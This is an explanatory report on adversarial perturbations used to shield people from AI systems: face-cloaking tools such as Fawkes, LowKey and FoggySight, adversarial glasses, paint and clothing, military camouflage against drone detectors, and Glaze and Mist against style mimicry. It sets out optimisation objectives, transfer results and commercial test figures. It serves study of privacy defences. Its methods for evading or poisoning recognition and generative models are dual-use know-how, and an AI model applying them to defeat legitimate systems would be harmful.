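# Adversarial perturbation as a public defense against AI systems

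## How small changes to an image mislead a model

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, usually a small one, computed to make the model misinterpret it. Images are the best-studied case. A person looking at a perturbed photograph typically notices nothing odd, while the model identifies the subject as someone or something else. Computer scientists first studied these perturbations as a weakness in the models. People have since used them to keep a company from recognising their faces, to keep an image generator from learning a painter's style, or to hide a vehicle from a drone. A perturbation is protective when people add it to their own data, or have someone add it for them, to prevent a use they do not want.

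*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) calls such attacks neutral tools whose effects depend on context and intent. The field has not settled on names for the two sides. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that alters people's photos before they upload them, and calls those people the "attackers". *Location Matters* (2026), a paper on protecting face photos from image generators, calls the people who collect the photos "adversaries". To avoid confusion, this report uses "protector" for whoever adds the perturbation and "model operator" for whoever collects the data, or trains or runs the model, that the perturbation targets.

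### From pixels to embeddings

An image reaches a model as a list of numbers. A colour photo of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel, and each number usually takes one of 256 levels. Comparing these numbers directly is a poor way to recognise faces, because two photos of the same woman in different light differ almost everywhere. So the largest part of a face recognition system, the feature extractor, turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of one person's photos closer together and those of different people further apart. To identify a new face, the system finds the known person whose embeddings are closest to the new photo's embedding.

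Developers often reuse a feature extractor. As Shan and colleagues explain, they can keep a trained extractor unchanged, add a few layers on top and train only those. A perturbation that moves an image's embedding therefore tends to mislead any model built on the extractor. Many image generators have a similar part, an encoder that compresses a picture before the rest of the model works on it, and protectors also target this encoder.

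To move an embedding, the protector has to know how changing each pixel affects it. The gradient gives the rate at which the output rises or falls as each number in the input increases slightly. The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients. In training, it works out how the model's error, called the loss, depends on the model's internal parameters, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes an attack as the same procedure with the parameters fixed. The attacker takes the gradient with respect to the input and adjusts the input to increase the loss. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," he says. In the talk's example, a classifier correctly labels a photo of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a perturbation that people can hardly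 see, it labels the photo guacamole with 99% confidence.

### The general problem

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the task as an optimisation. Given an image x, its correct label y and a model with parameters w, find an altered image x′ that

maximises loss(y, x′, w), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of x′ still in the range an image file allows. The number ε is the limit on visibility. What it means depends on how one measures the distance between the two images. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) sets the limit at 12/255; if that caps the change to any single colour value, as is usual, no value may move by more than 12 of its 255 steps. Fawkes uses a measure of structural difference that tries to follow what people notice.

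Fawkes also replaces the loss with a distance between embeddings. It picks photos of a very different person and searches for the change to the user's photo that brings its embedding as close as possible to that of one of those photos. The second person only provides a target, which speeds up the search and keeps the altered embedding from being so unusual that a model operator could spot it as an anomaly.

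The older *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) instead chose a wrong label first, then looked for the smallest change to the image that would make the model produce it.

Each version works in much the same way. The computer changes the image slightly in the direction indicated by the gradient, brings it back within the limit if it has gone over, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Fawkes runs 1,000 of these steps for each photo.

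### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why a solution can exist even when ε is very small. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. It classifies the image as "this is the person" if the total is above zero and "this is someone else" if it is below. Suppose the image has 10,000 grey pixels with values between 0 and 1, and some weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01.

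Someone who wants to mislead the model can lower each pixel by 0.01 where its weight is positive and raise it by 0.01 where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model misclassifies it. No pixel has changed by more than three of its 256 levels.

In general, if each of n pixels changes by ε and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the shift is ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on ε that keeps the change hard to see stays the same.

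The effect depends almost entirely on the direction in which each pixel changes. If each pixel were raised or lowered at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift from computed changes. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast in experiments on handwritten digits. A classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but computed changes about one-sixteenth as large made the classifiers they targeted wrong every time.

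Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small changes to accumulate. They supported this with a single-step method that changes every pixel by ε in the direction the gradient points. With ε at a quarter of the full pixel range, which is visible but leaves digits easy for people to read, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digit images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported a measurement that counts against this explanation. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the paper found many such pieces between an image and its perturbed version. The single-step method's directions also tended to cross more pieces than random directions did, whereas one would expect fewer if the linear account were right. The arithmetic shows how small changes can accumulate, but it probably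 doesn't fully explain how they mislead deep networks. Methods that take many steps handle the nonlinearity by recomputing the gradient as they go.

### Evasion and poisoning

Protectors can interfere with a model at two times. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur. Evasion changes the input to a finished model during use. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), work that dates from 2013, presents an early gradient-based method for evasion. A recent example is the artist Simon Weckert's "digital camouflage" shirt, which Koebler (2026) reports seeing in action in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. The shirt's pattern has to work on the camera's finished model as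 the wearer walks past.

Poisoning changes data that a model will train on or store as a reference, so that the model makes errors later. Fawkes is a poisoning tool, and its method is called cloaking. The user publishes perturbed photos, and a model operator gathers them and trains a recognition model, which learns an inaccurate representation of the user's face. When a street camera later takes an unperturbed photo of the user, the photo's embedding is far from all those stored under the user's name, so the model identifies the user as someone else.

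Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion because it works through someone else's training run. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes it as one optimisation nested inside another. The outer problem is to choose changes to the training images that make the finished model err. The inner problem is the training that produces that model, and in principle every trial change requires retraining it. One shortcut simulates a few steps of training and computes gradients through them. Another, feature collision, takes less computation because it leaves training out. It uses a fixed feature extractor and alters the poisoned images so that their embeddings move to a chosen region, which should lead training to attach the wrong label to that region. The paper counts Fawkes among the feature-collision methods.

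A perturbation computed well in advance can still be an evasion attack. Al-Maliki and colleagues describe a technique that "immunises" a photo before its owner shares it, so that an image generator produces unrealistic results when somebody tries to edit the photo. This is evasion because the perturbation acts on a finished model at the moment of use, even if the owner prepared it years earlier.

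### Surrogate models and transfer

All of these calculations need a model whose gradients the protector can compute, but protectors seldom have access to the model that will be used on their images. A person posting a holiday photo does not know who will copy it, which model they will use, or whether that model exists yet. Some attackers without access to a model's gradients can still send it test images and learn from its outputs, but someone posting a photo is usually unable to do even that. Protectors therefore compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, one they can access, and rely on transfer, which means that the perturbation also works on a model it was not computed for.

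Transfer is real but uneven. When Szegedy and colleagues computed minimal perturbations on one digit classifier and tried them on others, the error rates ran from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Demontis and colleagues explain much of this variation with a linear approximation. If the protector moves an image a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by roughly

ε × (size of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients).

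A target that reacts strongly to small changes is easier to mislead, and a surrogate helps to the extent that its gradient points the same way as the target's. The smoothness of the surrogate's loss also matters, because on an irregular surrogate the search can settle into a dip or peak that no other model shares. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that handle images and text together, where a step of the search may follow features peculiar to the surrogate and become unstable on other models.

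Fawkes shows how much a cloak's success can depend on the surrogate. Shan and colleagues uploaded cloaked photos of one co-author to commercial recognition services, then tested the services on uncloaked photos. Cloaks made with an ordinary surrogate defeated Microsoft's service every time, Amazon's 34% of the time and Face++'s none of the time. The team then trained the surrogate further on perturbed images to make it less sensitive to small changes, and the new cloaks defeated all three services every time. The test covered only one person's face, and Goldblum and colleagues report that later work found Fawkes ineffective against real-world systems.

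Another remedy is to compute the perturbation on several surrogates at once. *RAPID* (2026) presents a method that a text-to-image service can use to protect its output from rivals who want to train a copy of its model. Perturbations computed on a single surrogate transferred poorly to models with a very different type of encoder, but using an ensemble of surrogates considerably widened the range of models they worked on.

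Perturbations still transfer to newer and larger models. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), perturbations misled three commercial multimodal models, which take both images and text, in 66% of trials on average when the questions had fixed answers and 75% when the models described the image freely. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also reports transfer to frontier models, but warns that its rates may not hold for every unseen model or application.

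*Location Matters* computed perturbations for personal photos using the encoder of one open image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, and found that they also worked against other generators and other fine-tuning methods. The paper tested partial protection too, since friends may post unprotected photos of the same person. After fine-tuning on fully protected photos of a person, a detector found no face in 93% of the generated pictures. When only half of the photos were protected, it found no face in 69%.

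Even a perturbation that transfers well must keep working after the image is published. The protector cannot revise copies that others have saved, but the model operator can later change models or try purification, which is processing that removes a perturbation and keeps the content.

### Four settings

How much of this matters depends on who is protecting what. The table sets out the main cases.

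| Setting | Who perturbs | Model aimed at | When the perturbation must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | The person in the photo, or the wearer of a patterned garment | A face recognition model built from collected photos, or a detector behind a camera | For photos, when the operator trains on them or stores them, so that later matches fail. For garments, while the camera is watching |
| Artworks and photos | The artist, or the person who owns or appears in the photo | An image generator that someone fine-tunes on a few pictures or uses to edit one | During fine-tuning or editing, at any time after publication |
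| Training data | Artists, or companies that publish images others may scrape | A large model that learns from images gathered across the web | During a training run that includes the images |
| Military targets | The armed force that owns the vehicle or equips the soldier | An object detector on a drone or in a surveillance network | Live, as distance, angle and light change |

The second and third settings differ mainly in scale. Someone who fine-tunes a generator to imitate one painter may use only a handful of pictures, and all of them may be protected. A training set drawn from the whole web contains the same pictures among a vast number of clean ones.

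Military camouflage differs most from the invisible pixel changes described so far. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), from the Dutch institute TNO, computed patches for planes and ships too large for camouflage nets, and found that a patch covering a small part of the object could prevent its detection. Such a pattern can be quite visible, but it must still work after printing, in varying weather and when the camera moves. *VFACamou* (2026) requires its clothing patterns to keep working as a drone's distance and viewpoint change. Designers commonly optimise a pattern over many simulated views at once to achieve this. Patterns that work on a screen may still fail outdoors, and *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which tested its patterns on four generations of a popular detector, explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth.

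Some battlefield patterns may be designed without using a model's gradients. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (June 2026) that Russian forces in Ukraine had painted vehicles in vivid patterns like the dazzle camouflage of the First World War. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images used to train the drone's classifier. Humphreys expects any one paint job to work only briefly, because the other side can retrain the classifier on pictures of striped trucks, and the stripes then have to change again.

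## The case for hiding faces from recognition systems

The case for perturbing one's own photos rests on the claims that companies have copied billions of pictures of people's faces from the web without asking, and that the people in them have had almost no way to refuse. Someone who posts holiday photos for her friends to see has not agreed to let a company use them to identify her whenever a camera catches her in the street. A tool that changes the photos before she uploads them gives her a way to refuse.

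### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, which sells a search engine for faces, prompted much of this work. A customer uploads a photo of a stranger, and the service compares it with pictures from the web. In March 2020, Fortune (2020) put the database at 3 billion images from sites such as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, and named Walmart and the NBA among the clients outside law enforcement. By June 2024, the company's chief executive put it at 50 billion, and police searches had doubled in a year to 2 million, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* records a February 2026 agreement that gave US Customs and Border Protection access to more than 60 billion images. By autumn 2026, the company's profile in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* listed more than 70 billion. The recent figures are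 Clearview's own and count images, not people, but they imply that the database grew more than twentyfold in under seven years.

Facial recognition may soon reveal more than a person's name. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on the person's online identity, background and associates.

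Shan and colleagues, who built Fawkes, opened their argument with Clearview and added harms that don't involve the police, such as a stalker learning a stranger's name from one snapshot. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) argued that people must either keep their pictures out of public view or risk mass surveillance. Many people no longer have the first option. In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) pointed out that deleting or untagging a photo does not affect the copy a company already holds.

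People have some ways to refuse facial recognition, and Shan and colleagues advised users to invoke deletion rights where the law grants them. But legal enforcement is slow. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reported that Clearview was still contesting a fine from the UK's privacy regulator in October 2026. People can also keep their own photos private, but that doesn't affect the photos of them that friends, employers and newspapers publish.

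### Fawkes: storing a false reference

Fawkes works in four steps. Write Φ(x) for the embedding that a feature extractor computes from photo x.

1. **Choose a target.** The software draws a random set of people from a public dataset and averages the embeddings of each one's photos, which gives a centre C for each person. It measures how far each centre lies from the closest of the user's own photos and picks the person for whom that distance is largest.
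2. **Compute the cloak.** It pairs each of the user's photos x with a random photo x_T of the target, and searches for the change δ that

   minimises ‖Φ(x_T) − Φ(x + δ)‖, subject to |δ| < ρ.

Here |δ| measures the visible change, and ρ was 0.007 in the main tests. Each photo gets its own pattern, so an operator cannot find one pattern and subtract it from every photo. The user posts only the cloaked versions and removes her name from other people's pictures of her. When the operator collects the cloaked photos, its model learns a false reference for her. The model labels those photos correctly, so the operator sees nothing wrong, but it mistakes new, unaltered photos of her for someone else's.

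Cloaking can work even if the target is not in the operator's database, but the database must include someone else whose embedding is closer to the user's real one than the false reference is. In tests by Shan and colleagues, cloaking worked 68% of the time when the model covered only two people and more than 99% of the time when it covered more than six.

For the main tests, in 2020, the team trained four feature extractors, using two designs and two face datasets of about 3.1 million and about half a million images. They cloaked one person's photos, trained a recognition model on those and ordinary photos of dozens or hundreds of public figures, and counted how often the model misidentified new photos of the cloaked person. When the cloaking and the recognition model used the same extractor, the model misidentified the person every time. When the extractors differed, cloaks made with an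 extractor hardened against small image changes still succeeded at least 95% of the time. The perfect scores against commercial services, described in the previous section, came from 50 uploaded photos and 32 test photos of one co-author.

Uncloaked photos weaken protection the most. Once they made up more than 15% of the operator's pictures of a user, protection fell below 39%. To counter this, Shan and colleagues proposed that the user open a second account and fill it with pictures of another face, real or synthetic, perturbed so that their embeddings match those of her true face. The operator's model then also links those embeddings to the second account. With this account, protection stayed above 87% as long as less than 31% of the operator's photos of her were uncloaked. That figure assumes she knows which feature extractor the operator uses. When she had to prepare for four possible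 extractors at once, average protection stayed only above 65%.

The team also tested Fawkes against an operator whose model was hardened much more than the user's surrogate model. Protection dropped to 64%, but a more visible cloak restored it to 100%. The team did not expect Fawkes to be future-proof, and later researchers built systems that defeat both Fawkes and LowKey.

One objection is that criminals can cloak their photos too. Shan and colleagues acknowledged this, but expected Fawkes to hamper companies that build models from public images much more than agencies with legal access to photos of faces. This partly answers the objection, but it also means that Fawkes offers little to people worried about a government with its own photo archive.

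### LowKey: moving a photo away from itself

Cherepanova and colleagues thought Fawkes targeted the wrong kind of system. Fawkes assumes that the operator trains a model on the user's photos, but large commercial systems more often compare a new photo's embedding with a stored gallery of known ones. Because these systems don't train on the user's photos, the protector has to corrupt the stored embedding itself. Police may also work from a list of candidates, so a cloak fails if it only moves the right person from first place to third.

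LowKey drops the target person. It pushes the photo's embedding as far as it can from where it started, in any direction. Leaving out a scaling factor, it searches for the altered photo x′ that maximises

the average over i of [ ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(x′))‖² + ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α × (visible difference between x and x′).

The f_i are four feature extractors, which the method attacks together to improve transfer. A stands for finding, cropping and aligning the face, which commercial systems do first. G is a blur, included to force the perturbation to rely on smooth changes. In tests, an operator who blurred photos first could defeat perturbations computed without G, but not those computed with it.

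The main test used more than 100,000 photos of 530 people. Cherepanova and colleagues protected the gallery photos of 100 of them and held back a tenth of each person's photos to identify. For Amazon's service, they also added a million photos of strangers. The table gives the share of held-back photos that each service identified correctly in 2021.

| Gallery photos | Amazon, first match | Amazon, among first 50 | Microsoft, first match |
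|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, highest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The makers of a competing tool ran this comparison, though they used the Fawkes team's own code. Differences in test design probably explain much of the gap between these Fawkes results and the earlier perfect ones, since hiding one co-author in a small gallery is a different task from hiding a hundred people in a large one.

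LowKey visibly alters photos, changing skin texture and adding spots. When Cherepanova and colleagues made these changes slightly fainter, Amazon's service placed the right person among its first 50 matches 17.2% of the time, up from 2.4%. They suspected that nobody can fool a good face recognition system without visible changes. Large photos are harder to protect because the service's cropping and shrinking alters them more. In a smaller test on full-size photos of ten people, Amazon's top-50 rate was 32.5% at LowKey's strongest setting, compared with 98.5% without protection. Cutting the gallery to five photos per person lowered the 32.5% rate to 11%, so users are better protected if they post fewer and smaller pictures.

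### FoggySight: crowding out the old photos

Fawkes and LowKey work best for people whose unaltered photos nobody has collected yet, which by 2020 already excluded a great many people. If the operator of a recognition system holds even a few unaltered photos of someone, a new picture of her will tend to match them, however carefully she alters later photos. Evtimov and colleagues tested this and found that people gained little by altering only their own future photos in an arbitrary direction.

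Their answer was to have other people help. Volunteers perturb photos of themselves so that the embeddings land near the person who wants to hide, then post these decoys under their own names. A search for her should return a crowd of volunteers. To make a decoy from a photo x, the volunteer searches for the change δ that

minimises D(f(x + δ), v), with no pixel value changing by more than ε,

where f is the extractor, D is distance between embeddings, and v is a point near the hidden person's embeddings.

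The scheme's success depended heavily on the choice of target, v. The team tested it on 19 people with 50 clean photos each. When every volunteer aimed at the same photo of the person being hidden, her real name still came up first in 80 to 90% of searches. When each aimed at a randomly chosen photo of her, that fell to about 20%. Aiming at the average of her embeddings left her name first more often than random photos did, but it needed fewer decoys to have an effect, and the team used it on systems whose models they could not see.

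Two to four decoys per clean photo were enough when the operator's model was accessible. Microsoft's service identified people less than 10% of the time only with 36 decoys per clean photo and perturbations about twelve times larger. At that ratio, someone with 50 clean photos in a database would need 1,800 decoys.

Volunteers also take on risk. If one volunteer supplies too many of the decoys for a hidden person, the search may name that volunteer instead, and the searcher may then act against the wrong person. The scheme therefore has to spread decoys over many people. The hidden person also takes a risk by sharing her embeddings, which volunteers need to make the decoys, because earlier researchers had shown how to reconstruct a face from an embedding. A social network could run the scheme centrally, but only for photos on its own site. Evtimov and colleagues described the benefit as plausible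 deniability about who is in a picture, and warned that this is far from enough protection for anyone who must not be found.

### Glasses, patches and paint

Unlike Fawkes, LowKey and FoggySight, accessories worn to evade recognition change the picture a street camera takes, so in principle they could help even someone whose unaltered photos are all in the database. Shan and colleagues considered this approach but rejected it because the accessories were conspicuous and the methods they knew of needed full access to the exact model in use, so they would stop working when the model was updated.

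Printed glasses are the classic example. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues computed a pattern for the frames using only colours that a printer can reproduce. To find those colours, they printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour range, photographed it, and used the colours the camera recorded, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that they then cut out the printed frames and stuck them on a real pair. The glasses fooled models trained on five people from the lab and five celebrities, far fewer faces than in a search through billions of photos. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reproduces a picture of one of the researchers wearing a pair to pass as the actress Milla Jovovich. Someone hiding from recognition only needs the system to fail to find her, and passing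 as a specific person may cause that person trouble.

Other researchers looked for a larger area to alter than eyeglass frames provide. One group put a computed sticker on a hat, which lowered the wearer's chance of being recognised. Another put stickers on glasses or the forehead and misled ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, in physical tests. In 2018 researchers fitted a cap with small infrared lights that shone dots onto the wearer's face. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a test with projected light on 50 people, a method people are unlikely to use in daily life because it requires a projector. The test exposed weaknesses in two open-source systems and a commercial one, both with and without access to the model's internals.

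Face paint is more practical, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of it. Some earlier makeup attacks had to be computed separately for each wearer, but its method produces a single pattern of stripes or chevrons that anyone can paint on. The method uses gradients to optimise only the pattern's width, angle and colours, instead of every pixel. The minimum width is a sixteenth of the image, because dozens of fine lines would be impractical to paint on a face.

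In simulation, a chevron pattern computed on one older model cut that model's accuracy to 0.6%. The same pattern left accuracy at 57.9% and 36.4% on two other models, and these figures rose to 83.1% and 70.8% when the colours were restricted to a fixed palette. Borsukiewicz and colleagues then took 1,120 photos of 20 people wearing three patterns in face paint. The paint worked well against convolutional networks, the older type of image model, and unevenly against transformers, the newer type. It was less effective on real faces than in simulation, but the patterns and models mostly ranked in the same order.

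That shortfall is typical of anything worn. *Face De-Identification*, a survey of the field by Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), lists what can weaken a worn pattern: a change of angle or distance, movement, different light, weather, or something partly covering it. Printing loses some colours. The camera then adds noise, corrects the white balance and compresses the picture, and patterns computed without allowing for these steps lose much of their effect. A digital filter that removes noise may also remove a patch. The wearer cannot recompute the pattern on the spot when any of these conditions change.

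The usual remedy, called expectation over transformations, is to optimise a pattern over many simulated changes of scale, rotation and lighting. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that flat stickers made this way still fit poorly on a face, which curves and moves. Other designs follow the shape of the head more closely. One, a 3D-printed mask, improves transfer to unknown models and can get past checks for fake faces, but it requires special printing and a precise fit.

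Patterned clothing is mostly designed to fool person detectors, the models that decide whether a picture contains a person, rather than face recognition systems. Researchers have printed bright patches on sweatshirts and T-shirts for this purpose. If the patches fail, the wearer's face is still fully visible to a face recognition system. Cherepanova and colleagues noted that such garments had fooled realistic detectors but did not work consistently across settings.

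### Face-scanning apps and street use in 2025 and 2026

Demand for something wearable rose as US immigration agents began scanning faces in the street. Their phone app, Mobile Fortify, searches several government databases for a person's face. The privacy group EPIC (2025) reported in November 2025 that the immigration agency ICE lets nobody opt out and keeps the data for 15 years, including US citizens' data. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes the app's use throughout a large enforcement campaign in Minnesota early in 2026. In June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported a plan to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand agencies, and *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) found that some local police already had one.

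The complaint that people cannot refuse is strongest here, because the person being scanned has no say, but this is also where the tools work least well. Cloaking one's social media pictures does not change the photos in a government database, and an agent standing a metre away can tell someone to take off their glasses. Cloaks could matter more in searches that use Clearview, whose pictures come from the web. ICE also has a contract with Clearview, which Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* dates to September 2025.

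Protesters have mostly turned to makeup. L.A. Taco's *Can Anti-Surveillance Makeup Protect Protesters from Facial Recognition Software?* describes tutorials that spread on TikTok, YouTube and Twitter during protests against the immigration raids. They teach a style called CV Dazzle, which the artist Adam Harvey devised in 2010 and protesters also used in 2020. L.A. Taco concluded that it probably doesn't work. Harvey tested the original designs on software that is long out of use, and although he updated some of them in 2020, ordinary protesters can't check a design against the software police use now. Bold makeup also makes the wearer easier for officers to spot, and oil-based makeup holds tear gas against the skin.

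In July 2025, the eyewear company Zenni launched ID Guard, a lens coating that reflects near-infrared light. Help Net Security's *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking* (2025) relayed the company's description of the coating as a way to disrupt unwanted tracking. 404 Media tested a pair for *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*. The glasses blacked out the wearer's eyes on infrared cameras and stopped an iPhone from unlocking by face, but they had no effect on an ordinary camera in daylight, which is what most people would use to photograph a stranger and run a search.

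The coating blocks light rather than exploiting how a model processes a face, so it is not strictly an adversarial perturbation. Neither are the masks, bandanas and sunglasses that the American Civil Liberties Union advised people to wear, according to L.A. Taco. Covering the face does not depend on transfer to an unknown model, and the wearer can see whether the covering is still in place. But it leaves clothing, tattoos and gait visible, and newer surveillance systems can use those too.

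## The case for shielding artworks and personal photos from image generators

An image generator can use someone's photo to make fake pictures of them, and it can use an illustrator's portfolio to make new work that looks like theirs. People could prevent this by keeping their pictures off the web, but many artists find clients by posting samples there. The tools in this section are meant to let people publish pictures that others can view but that generators cannot usefully copy or edit.

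### Style mimicry

The easiest way to imitate an artist is to name them in the prompt. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Glaze* that this works for the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski because many of his pictures appear in training data with his name attached. To imitate someone less famous, the imitator fine-tunes a generator, which means training an existing model a little further on a small set of the artist's pictures. Twenty can be enough. The imitator downloads the pictures, captions each with a short description and the artist's name, and trains the model for about 18 minutes on a low-end consumer graphics card. The model can then produce pictures of any subject in the artist's style when a prompt includes their name. Researchers call this style mimicry. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user trained a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave it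 away.

Shan and Wenger, who had worked on Fawkes, joined other Chicago researchers to build Glaze after professional artists contacted the group in September 2022. The team surveyed about 1,200 people, nearly all full-time or freelance artists. Of the artists, 97% expected mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, 88% expected it to discourage students, and 24% believed AI art had already affected their own job security. Almost all of the artists posted work online, and about half of those who did had removed some of it or expected to post less. Of that half, 55% thought doing so would significantly affect their careers.

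Many respondents objected less to AI art than to companies taking their work without permission or payment. One said they would have no problem with AI art if artists were asked and paid. According to the Glaze team's website, poor copies also spread online, often with the artist's name still in the file's metadata, and dilute the artist's reputation. They can also crowd the originals out of search results, where clients look.

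This evidence is limited because the survey's respondents came through artists' own professional networks, and Karla Ortiz, an artist who helped the project, was the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against AI companies. The survey also shows what worried artists expected and doesn't measure lost income. But the complaint about consent doesn't depend on the size of those losses.

### The encoder and the denoiser

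Most open image generators are latent diffusion models, which *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) describes briefly. An encoder compresses a picture into a latent representation. During training, the software adds random noise to this representation, and a network called the denoiser learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the text prompt, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. To edit an existing picture, the model starts from a noisy version of that picture's representation.

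Write z_t for the representation after t steps of added noise, ε for the noise, and ε_θ(z_t, t) for the denoiser's prediction. Training makes the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

as small as possible. Fine-tuning continues this training on the imitator's few pictures and usually leaves the encoder unchanged.

A shield can therefore target the encoder, the denoiser, or both. If it misleads the encoder, every later step works from a wrong representation. A shield that targets the denoiser raises the prediction error described above, so the model is fine-tuned on images it cannot process correctly. Glaze targets the encoder, Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser, and Mist targets both by default.

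### Glaze: moving a picture toward another style

Shan and colleagues first tried the face cloaks Fawkes and LowKey on artworks, and both performed poorly even when the changes were highly visible. A face recognition model keeps mostly information about identity, but an image generator has to rebuild the whole picture, so its encoder also keeps objects, positions and colours. A cloak that alters all of these features leaves little of its limited visible change for style. Glaze tries to alter only style. Nobody has a mathematical definition of artistic style, so Glaze uses a second picture as a guide.

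1. **Choose a target style.** The software computes the average embedding of the artist's work and of each of many candidate styles (1,119 in the tests). It keeps the candidates whose distance from the artist falls between the 50th and 75th percentiles and picks one at random. The artist gets the most protection by using the same target for every piece.
2. **Repaint the picture.** A style-transfer model turns the artwork x into a version in the target style T, written Ω(x, T). A portrait stays the same portrait, but now looks like, say, a Van Gogh.
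3. **Compute the cloak.** The software searches for the change δ that

   minimises ‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α × max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0).

Φ is the encoder. The first term pulls the cloaked picture's encoding toward the repainted picture's encoding. Since the two pictures share their content, this should mostly affect style. The second term penalises any LPIPS difference above the limit p, where LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. The main tests used p = 0.05 and 500 steps per picture.

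The artist then posts the cloaked version. A generator fine-tuned on enough such pictures links the artist's name to a blend of their own style and the target. Shan and colleagues argue that even a partial shift helps, because any change in how a generator represents a style shows up somewhere in its pictures, and an imitation has to be good to be useful. A face recognition system, by contrast, outputs one name or another, so a small shift may not change the result.

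To evaluate Glaze, the team collected 26 to 34 private pieces from each of four working artists and checked that none were in the public datasets used to train generators. It added 30 works by each of 195 historical painters. It then fine-tuned generators on 80% of each artist's pieces, with and without Glaze applied, and had them produce pictures from captions of the remaining 20%.

Artists judged the results for 13 of these painters and illustrators. Each judge saw four originals beside four imitations and rated the protection on a five-point scale. At least ten people rated each case. The table gives the share who chose "successful" or "very successful".

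| Generator and artists copied | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, working artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, historical artists | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega, working artists | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| Commercial mimicry service, working artists | 6.2% | 92.5% |

DALL·E-mega's starting figure is higher because it is a weaker model that imitated artists badly even without cloaking. Protection stayed above 90% when Glaze computed the cloak on a different encoder from the imitator's, and it was 87.2% when only a quarter of the imitator's training pictures were cloaked.

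Using artists as judges makes sense because whether a picture captures someone's style is a matter of trained opinion. But these judges had a stake in the tool, and some artists in the survey said they could spot differences between originals and imitations that the public would miss. A client might accept an imitation that a fellow artist would reject. This is less worrying because the judges gave low scores when Glaze was not used, so they were not counting ordinary flaws as protection. An automatic test, which used a model to check whether the imitation still belonged to the artist's genre, gave similar results.

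### Mist and Anti-DreamBooth: adding the denoiser

Liang and Wu (2023) designed Mist because existing shields tended to work against one method of copying and fail against another. Mist also pulls the encoding toward a target, but the target is a dense pattern made of the word "MIST", not the same artwork in another style. Its default mode adds the denoiser's error and searches for the change δ that

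maximises w × (denoiser's prediction error) − ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖,

where E is the encoder, y is the target pattern and w sets the balance between the two aims.

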